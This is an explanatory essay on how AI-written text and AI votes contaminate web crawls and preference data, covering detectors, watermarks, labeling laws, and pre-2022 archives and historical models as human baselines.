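If a share c of the pages contains AI text, the share that remains after filtering is:

$$\text{remaining AI share} = \frac{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,c}{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,c + \text{specificity}\,(1-c)}$$

Suppose 2,400 of 10,000 pages contain AI text, in line with the estimate of 24 percent for August 2026. A filter that removes 80 percent of them and wrongly removes 1 percent of the human pages leaves 480 AI pages and 7,524 human ones, so 6 percent of the remaining pages contain AI text.

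| AI pages caught | Human pages wrongly removed | Remaining AI share | Human pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1.6% | 76 |
| 80% | 1% | 6.0% | 76 |
| 50% | 1% | 13.8% | 76 |
| 36% | 1% | 17.0% | 76 |
| 80% | 10% | 6.6% | 760 |
| 86% | 14% | 4.9% | 1,064 |

The 36 percent in the fourth row is the share of AI texts that Open Pangram caught in a non-English collection. The last row assumes that both of ModernBERT's error rates equal its overall error rate on unfamiliar text. Wrongly removing human pages hardly changes the remaining AI share, so a developer who watches only that share could discard a lot of human writing without noticing.

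Even a mediocre filter can make a large difference to preference training. In the earlier example of an exact-match reward, the best guess became the model's word once AI text exceeded about 14 percent of the corpus. A filter that cut the share from 24 to 6 percent would make the human word the best guess again. The same cut among forum answers would reduce the share of random pairs with at least one model-written answer from 42 to about 12 percent.

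These calculations assume that the AI text a filter misses is typical of all AI text. But the filter removes the most recognizable examples, so the AI text that remains comes disproportionately from newer models, short answers and pages that people and models wrote together.

### Why detectors miss some AI text

Edited text is hard to classify because it reflects the choices of both a person and a model. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reviews detection research and describes a test on Russian texts in which a detector recognized freely generated text with 99 percent accuracy but machine translations with only 62 percent. A translation takes its content and much of its structure from the original, so it contains fewer of the model's own choices for a detector to recognize. The paper also cites research showing that expert editing makes model-written text harder to detect.

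It is also unclear what a filter should do with these pages. If someone wrote a detailed repair guide and had a chatbot correct the grammar, removing the page would exclude the chatbot's phrasing but also lose the writer's knowledge.

Detectors are unreliable on short answers because each word choice is only weak evidence about the author, and a detector has to combine many of them. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that short documents carry too little signal to classify individually. This is a bigger problem for preference data than for ordinary training text, because many forum answers are only a few sentences long.

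Detectors are trained on text from models that exist at the time, so they can miss text from newer ones. In one test that Kirichenko cites, some detectors caught none of the AI text from unfamiliar sources when researchers allowed them to wrongly flag only 1 percent of human text. People also adapt. After lists of typical chatbot words became public, those words became less common in scientific abstracts.

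### Which human writing gets flagged

Detectors wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. They tend to flag essays by people who learned English as a second language, according to research that Kirichenko reviews. Kirichenko also studies whether the conditions under which people write have a similar effect. A strict template or house style limits a writer's choice of words, which could make the text look more like a model's.

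Kirichenko collected 803 Russian texts published before 2022 and generated 1,079 more with four recent models, then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart using 22 features of style. Kirichenko tested the classifier on 18 splits of the collection, each of which held back a source, genre, topic or other group from training.

| Human texts | Wrongly flagged, median split | Wrongly flagged, worst split |
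|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| Scientific texts | 6.6% | 52.1% |
| Translations | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| News | 1.3% | 6.6% |

At the median rates, a filter would barely change the balance between science and news, but in the worst case it would remove half of the scientific writing.

These differences do not show that strict rules caused the errors, because all the texts in the most formal category were scientific, so formality and genre cannot be separated. Kirichenko therefore compared texts that the same model wrote for the same task under different instructions. A strict editorial brief raised the average score on a style index by 3.3 points out of 100 and the classifier's estimated probability of AI authorship by 5 percentage points. Two other measures showed no clear change. Instructions alone can therefore make some detectors rate a text as more machine-like, though the study did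 not test this on people.

Formatting also affected the verdicts. Removing the markers for bold type from one article changed no words, but it changed which lines the software treated as headings. The classifier's estimated probability of AI authorship fell from at least 97 percent to at most 23 percent in all six applicable versions of the model. Developers extract training data from web pages in different ways, so they may get different verdicts on the same page.

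### Judging a whole corpus

SynthSentry, a method by Myakala and colleagues, gives a whole collection one score, which may be enough for a developer deciding whether to use an entire archive. It measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much each text's predictability varies across three small language models. AI text tends to have fewer rare phrases and less variation in predictability across the models.

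The score is the distance between these measurements and those from a reference collection that predates the widespread use of chatbots:

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here f holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in the reference collection, and Σ describes how they vary together. If two uncorrelated measurements were 3 and 4 standard deviations from their averages and the third was at its average, the score would be 5. Dividing by Σ prevents related measurements from counting twice.

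The evidence for SynthSentry is still slight. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues built collections of 20 documents by mixing clean sentences with repetitive ones they had written by hand. SynthSentry's score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of repetitive text, but word variety alone did better, at 0.97. They also tested text from four small language models, with only 12 generated and 12 human documents for each. None of the generated text came from recursive training.

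The researchers then removed the most suspicious parts of a small corpus in which 70 percent of the text was repetitive or generated, and trained a model on the rest. A model trained on the unfiltered corpus had already learned nearly all of its eight invented facts, so filtering had little room to improve recall. Removing 75 percent of the parts also deleted some of the facts, and the model trained on what remained recalled fewer of them.

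The computation required is another obstacle. Scoring a billion tokens took an estimated 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours with unoptimized software, so a trillion tokens would take millions. Graphics processors would presumably reduce this time a great deal, and a faster first check could limit the use of the three models to doubtful parts of the corpus.

### How a text watermark works

Detectors look for differences between human and model writing, and those differences could shrink as models improve. Watermarking deliberately adds a difference. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, adds its watermark as the model generates text.

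At each position in a text, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The scores look random to anyone without the key. In the simplest version, software draws two candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The full method runs a knockout tournament among many candidates, with new scores in each round. A tournament between two candidates leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so the watermark doesn't have to make the writing worse.

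Someone with the key can later recalculate the scores of the tokens in a text. In ordinary text they average about 0.5. In the two-candidate version, the average for watermarked text is:

$$\text{average score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and the sum is the probability that both draws produce the same token, in which case there is no choice to make between them.

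| Model's probabilities | Average score | Evidence in 25 tokens | Evidence in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 50% each | 0.625 | 1.3 standard deviations | 3.5 standard deviations |
| One at 95%, one at 5% | 0.524 | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |

A short watermarked answer is hard to identify, because a result of 1.3 standard deviations occurs by chance in about one in ten unwatermarked texts. Factual statements and computer code are also hard to identify, because the model often has only one good choice for the next token. Using more rounds adds evidence only where the model has more than one good choice.

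Unlike a detector's scores, a watermark's scores depend on a random key and not on style. Formal or second-language writing should therefore not cause more false alarms than other writing, although repeated phrases can distort the test.

Watermarks would be useful for filtering crawls only if every major provider added one and gave developers a way to test for it. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Paraphrasing or translating a text also weakens the watermark, because the new words no longer follow its pattern.

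Providers could instead save everything their models write and let developers search for matches. Kirichenko cites an experiment in which paraphrasing reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent, while a search through 15 million stored outputs still detected 80 to 97 percent of the paraphrased texts. But storing every output would require users to trust the provider with their private conversations.

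### Labels and labeling laws

A publisher can also label a text as model-written. Some labels carry a cryptographic signature, which lets others check who issued the label and whether anyone has changed the text since. The signature does not prove that the label is true, since a person can paste in a chatbot's answer and sign it as their own. When someone copies the text to another page, the copy usually lacks the signature.

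Laws can make such labels more common. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. It exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied, so much edited text could remain unmarked. China's labeling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must also check for such labels.

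These rules suit images and video better than web text. A forum comment is not a separate file with its own metadata, and people can copy it without its label. Developers may also discard labels when they extract a page's main text, so they would have to check for labels first. A law also does not add labels to pages published before it took effect.

A label therefore helps a developer remove a text, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a person wrote it.

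### Whether removing AI text improves a model

Filtering AI text out of a crawl is worth the effort only if that text makes models worse. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 report on an open dataset built from Common Crawl, offers an early test. For each crawl, the developers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on separate random samples of 27 billion tokens, making 192 models in total. Benchmark scores differed considerably between crawls, and models trained on the last few crawls scored well.

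To see whether AI text might have contributed, the developers counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that AI text did not seem to drastically harm models of this size and might even help them, but left open whether this holds for much larger training runs.

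This is reassuring about crawls up to early 2024, when only about 7 percent of pages contained AI text, if we project backward using the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues. Crawls also differ in many other ways, and the developers could not explain the differences in scores. Benchmark scores might not reveal a loss of rare facts or a change in what a model treats as a good answer.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) makes a broader case against filtering, reporting that it appears to matter less as developers use more computing power and may eventually not matter at all. However, the paper's data predate 2023 and probably contain little AI text. The paper also predicts that filtering will remain important when computing power is limited.

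### Filtering by quality instead of origin

A developer could also keep good text whether a person or a model wrote it. The strongest evidence for this comes from text that developers generate on purpose. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard component of language-model training in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports better overall performance from a mixture of equal parts synthetic and web text. Removing an accurate, clear explanation because a model wrote it could make the training data worse.

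Quality filters often rely on a model to judge text. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, the language model Llama 3 rated sample pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The developers trained a classifier on these ratings and kept the pages it scored at least 3, which removed 92 percent of the dataset. The rating criteria, given in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), include coherence, good organization, and a clear and consistent style. Chatbots usually write this way, so the filter may favor their text.

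The filter also changed which human writing the resulting models could predict. The table compares perplexity after training on the two versions.

| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

Filtering for educational value made the models better at predicting scientific papers and much worse at predicting informal writing. Kirichenko's classifier had the opposite bias and flagged scientific texts most often. A developer who used both would lose some formal text to the classifier and a great deal of casual text to the educational filter.

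Provenance filters and quality filters cannot replace each other. Myakala and colleagues point out that a fluent, well-written and entirely synthetic corpus would pass a quality filter. This matters most when a developer wants to learn what people prefer, since a model that judges quality may favor the standards the developer is trying to check.

### When the text is human but the vote is not

A text detector examines the answers in a preference pair but not the label. Suppose two people answered a question in 2015 and an AI agent upvoted one of the answers in 2026. A perfect detector would pass both answers, and the agent's vote would still count. It would also miss a label from a paid rater who asked a chatbot which answer is better. If models supply a fifth of the labels in a collection of human-written answers, they still supply a fifth after filtering.

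Removing a model-written answer does not undo its effect on votes for other answers either. Readers who upvoted it might otherwise have upvoted a similar human answer below it. In that case, the human answer still looks less popular in the filtered data than it would if the model's answer had never been posted.

Filtering with a biased detector can skew the preference data. If the detector often mistakes well-structured human answers for AI text, filtering removes many of these answers, and fewer of the remaining pairs include one that won. The reward model is then trained on less evidence that people like structure.

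Visible labels can also change how readers vote. Kirichenko cites a study in which telling people that a text came from AI changed their ratings more than the text itself did. On a forum that labels AI answers, votes would therefore partly measure what readers think of AI. A developer could still use these votes, but could not combine them with votes cast before the labels as if they measured the same thing.

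Text detectors and watermarks can't show whether a person or a program cast a vote, because a vote contains no text. The platform may have records of the account's age, the timing of its votes and whether software controlled it, but a crawler usually saves only the vote total. Archived copies of a page can at least show how many votes an answer had before chatbots became common.

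## Anchoring to text and votes from before 2022

Detectors, watermarks and labels are meant to separate human text from AI text after the two have mixed. A developer can also use text and votes from before that mixing as a human baseline. The usual cutoff is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some projects stop at the end of 2021, because people could already publish text from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, during 2022.

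A developer could train only on data from before 2022, or make it a fixed share of every new training set. They could also use the old votes to train a reward model and never update it, or keep them as a baseline for measuring changes in newer preference data. A baseline needs only a few thousand comparisons, while a training set needs trillions of tokens.

### Low-background text

People who favor a cutoff often compare old text with low-background steel. Steel made after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 contains radioactive traces that disturb sensitive instruments, so manufacturers turned to older steel, including steel from German warships scuttled in 1919. Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge, makes this comparison in an interview cited in Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet So Badly*. He is fairly confident that data collected before 2022 contain little or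 no AI text.

The programmer John Graham-Cumming lists such collections on a website named after the steel. They include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books, and the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public software code from February 2020 that GitHub stored in a former mine in Svalbard.

The comparison with steel is imperfect because any number of developers can copy an archive, whereas a manufacturer can use a piece of salvaged steel only once. Unlike the steel, however, archived text goes out of date.

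Wordfreq is a database of how often people use words in more than 40 languages. According to 404 Media, its sources included Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, Twitter and Reddit. In 2024, its creator, Robyn Speer, announced that the data would end in 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since then. Speer gives the example of "delve", which ChatGPT uses so often that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. Bestvater and colleagues found that the frequency of a group of such words only doubled on web pages with known dates, so the size of the increase depends on the source.

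Speer also stopped because X and Reddit no longer offered free data, and because Speer did not want to do work that could benefit generative AI. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how badly AI text had distorted the counts. The frozen database is still a useful baseline for word counts from newer crawls, although differences could come from changes in how people write as well as from AI text.

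### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have gone much further back and trained language models only on text from before a chosen year. They mostly want to study the past or test predictions, and an ordinary model has already been trained on text about what happened next. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully undo the effect of that training.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913*, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that Göttlich's team trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

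The table shows Luo and colleagues' results on two multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and ARC-Easy consists of grade-school science questions. Random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Period of the text | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.1% | 43.3% |
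| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9% | 77.4% |

Talkie does about as well as GPT-2 XL, which is an eighth of its size. For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on FineWeb with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. This model did better on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

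Scanning errors probably explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

These results are weak evidence about a cutoff in 2021, when most new text was already digital and far more of it existed. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, trained on about 100 billion tokens per year. The largest has 4 billion parameters. The main drawback of training only on text from before 2022 would be that the model would have to look up every later law, discovery or software version.

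### Modern preferences in models trained on old text

Levine and colleagues could not keep modern preferences out of their model, talkie. They first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books to teach it to answer questions. They then had a current chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to favor the ones Claude judged better. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie was "speaking in listicles" after this training. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably shapes talkie's behavior, and hope to use models trained on old text as judges instead.

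Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. Each training answer could contain only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Software rejected answers that broke this rule. A modern language model then ranked the rest, and the researchers kept the top 1,000 for their smaller training set. Claude Opus wrote the matching questions. A modern model's preferences can therefore influence training through the choice of answers, even when nearly every word in them comes from before 1914.

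A developer whose pretraining data ends in 2021 would face the same problem if a current chatbot supplied the preference labels, because those labels would still shape the model's standards.

### A fixed share of every training set

A developer who also wants current knowledge can mix text from before 2022 into each new training set. In theory, a steady supply of human text limits both collapse and drift, though the amount required depends on the assumptions. In practice, this is hard to sustain because the archive stays the same size while training sets grow.

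In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) of the research institute Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure allows for using the same text more than once. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The stock from before 2022 is smaller, and no developer has all of it.

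Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of good text from before the cutoff. The table shows the largest share of a training set that this text could fill.

| Size of the training set | Each old text used once | Each old text used four times |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 67% | 100% |
| 50 trillion | 20% | 80% |
| 100 trillion | 10% | 40% |
| 400 trillion | 2.5% | 10% |

The last column is realistic because *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that text repeated up to four times is almost as useful as new text. A fixed archive can therefore supply a substantial share for some time, but repeating it does not add facts it lacks.

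### Freezing a reward model

A reward model needs much less data, and Stack Exchange is an obvious source. Unlike an ordinary crawl, its public data files give the day of each vote and keep earlier versions of edited posts. A developer could restore each answer to its wording on the cutoff date, count only the votes cast by then, and pair answers to the same question. The developer could also keep only pairs in which the later answer scored higher, to reduce the advantage of posting early.

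The developer would then train a reward model on these pairs and never update it. The base language model should also have learned only from text written before the cutoff. WorldPM, for example, started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024, so it could have picked up associations from chatbot text during pretraining even if all the votes it trained on had been from 2015.

None of the experiments described here tested a preference model trained on text and votes from before 2022 as a fixed standard over several generations. Askell and colleagues trained preference models in 2021, but used them to prepare for training on newer labels.

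A frozen reward model could lose accuracy quickly just because people start discussing new things. In the *PrefPalette* study, a standard reward model trained on Reddit votes from 2022 was much less accurate on pairs from January 2023 than in the main test. ChatGPT was barely two months old at the time, so AI text is unlikely to explain most of the drop, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

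In the other result, Rosset and colleagues' vote-trained model gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people had rated highly. A frozen reward model might therefore penalize real improvements as well as chatbot habits. If developers relied on it alone, later models would also move toward its mistakes, as they do with the fixed verifier in Yi and colleagues' analysis. Developers could use it more safely by comparing its scores with those of a current reward model and having people examine the answers whose scores differ most.

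### Old pairs as a yardstick

Old preference pairs can also help researchers measure whether standards have changed without judging whether the change is good. The following invented numbers are for pairs in which only one answer uses headings or lists.

| Answers written | Judged by | Structured answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Forum voters before the cutoff | 55% |
| Before the cutoff | New raters in 2026 | 58% |
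| In 2026 | Forum voters in 2026 | 65% |

A developer with only the two sets of forum votes would see a 10-point rise but could not tell whether the voters or the answers had changed. Showing the old pairs to new raters helps separate the two. Here, changes in how people judge account for 3 points, and differences between old and new answers account for the other 7. For example, structured answers may have become more accurate, or may now share other features that voters like.

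Paid raters differ from forum voters, which could also explain the 3 points. The developer should have the same raters judge some of the 2026 pairs and subtract any usual difference between raters and voters. The old pairs should also cover subjects on which the right answer has not changed, since a new rater may correctly reject advice that was good in 2021.

This test is affordable. With separate random samples, about 4,300 comparisons per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 55 to 58 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. At Lambert's prices of one to ten dollars per comparison, 4,300 new judgments would cost between $4,300 and $43,000. Comparing raters with voters would require more judgments.

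A frozen reward model could check millions of new pairs by measuring how often it agrees with the votes, but falling agreement would be hard to interpret. Work on historical models illustrates the problem. Luo and colleagues measured how much an event's description surprised a model:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{text})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Here p(text) is the probability the model gives to the description. If it gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the result is 1 bit per byte. For models trained only on old text, surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events. A measure based on old text would likewise change when new subjects appeared, even if people had written every word.

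Changes in style have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. If reward models also do better on the style of their own period, a frozen one may give modern answers low scores for their wording alone. Tracking particular features, such as lists or length, would be more informative than tracking total agreement.

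None of the studies described here ran this comparison on preference data. Researchers have used old text as a baseline for word counts and detector errors, but that doesn't show whether readers' standards have changed.

### Dates that cannot be trusted

A crawler can only save text that already exists, so an archive from 2021 cannot contain text from ChatGPT. A page saved in 2026 may say it dates from 2015, but its owner could have revised it with a chatbot since then. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues also warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that people can easily change date stamps.

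A developer who wants old text should therefore use old archives instead of filtering a new one by publication date. When deduplicating, the Olmo 3 developers kept the latest copy of each page, but a developer building a baseline of human-written text should keep the earliest.

Even careful teams let through some text from after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. Talkie can also give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

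These leaks seem to be rare. No historical model answered more than 0.1 percent of questions about events after its cutoff fully correctly, or 0.9 percent when the year could be wrong. But the test would miss many leaks, because the models also did poorly on questions about earlier events. The best, talkie, answered 34.5 percent of those fully correctly.

### Old text that machines wrote

Software was already producing web text before 2022, especially by machine translation. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences from web crawls that predate ChatGPT. They found that 57 percent of the sentences had versions in at least three languages, and the poor quality of many of these translations suggested machine translation. The collection was built from translated text, so the 57 percent does not apply to the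 web as a whole.

The problem is worst in languages with little text online. Thompson and colleagues found that machine translations made up a large part of all web content in those languages. A program wrote most of the Wikipedia articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, years before ChatGPT. Using only text from before 2022 therefore does not produce a human baseline for such languages.

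For English, the case for a cutoff is much stronger. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on early pages, and it flagged almost none of them. But the detector is designed to detect the output of modern language models and may not recognize older machine translation.

### What a frozen baseline leaves out

A baseline from 2021 lacks later knowledge and vocabulary, and it includes no votes from people who have come online since. It also has the same gaps as its sources. For example, a single Harvard library collection supplied 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, and the model's sources are mostly American and British. Göttlich and colleagues summarize another researcher's argument that historical models are never neutral, because they depend on which documents survived, which were digitized, and which languages dominated.

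Old votes have similar gaps. Many Stack Exchange voters in 2021 were programmers, and the votes reflect the voters' tastes and mistakes, including any bias toward familiar tools or confident writing. The talkie and TypewriterLM developers both warn that their models can produce text that people today would find offensive. Values have changed less since 2021 than since 1913, but a developer who treats old votes as the correct standard would still count every later change in values as an error.

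### New human judgments

A developer can avoid some of these gaps by continuing to collect human data and recording when and how people produced it. For example, raters could write answers and judge pairs under supervision, without access to a chatbot. Each year, new raters could judge pairs on new subjects along with some of the previous year's pairs. The repeated pairs would link the yearly samples and show how judgments had changed.

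At a dollar each, paid human judgments to replace WorldPM's 15 million pairs would cost $15 million. Paid raters might also use ChatGPT instead of their own judgment. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, one of the researchers who studied chatbot use among crowd workers, told Scientific American that it makes labeling text much easier and gives extremely good results. Collecting judgments under supervision is more practical for an evaluation set than for a whole training set.

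Developers can also look for human data by licensing it from platforms, which can sell the account and voting records that a crawl lacks. A license does not guarantee that people wrote the text, so a developer would still have to check.

### Who can use the archives

Burden and colleagues argue that old data could protect established companies from competition. Email, messaging and grammar-checking services hold huge amounts of private text from before 2022 that newcomers cannot get. Companies with popular chatbots can also ask millions of users which of two answers they prefer.

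To widen access, Burden and colleagues propose requiring the holders of large, uncontaminated datasets to share them for a reasonable fee. A trusted body, such as an international organization, could hold the data and charge developers for access. If copying would expose sensitive text, developers could train on the data without receiving a copy. Opening private messages to more developers would still raise serious privacy concerns.

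Existing law is unlikely to achieve this soon. Under European Union competition law, a newcomer usually has to show that the holder is dominant, abused this position by refusing access, and had no good reason to refuse. Burden and colleagues consider these requirements very hard to meet. Such cases take years, longer than most young companies can wait.

The competition argument is weaker for public web pages than for votes and private text, because anyone can download Common Crawl's old archives. Few newcomers or university researchers could afford what Reddit charges for its archives. Speer exaggerates in complaining that only OpenAI would pay Reddit's price, since Google also signed a deal with Reddit in 2024.

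Access to Stack Exchange's votes is also in dispute. Since 2024, the company has asked people who download its data files to agree not to use them to train large language models. Many contributors objected, because they had published their answers under a Creative Commons license that permits reuse with attribution. The Internet Archive still hosts older copies of the files, with votes from before the cutoff. It is unsettled whether a developer who trains a reward model on these copies has to credit the people who wrote the answers.
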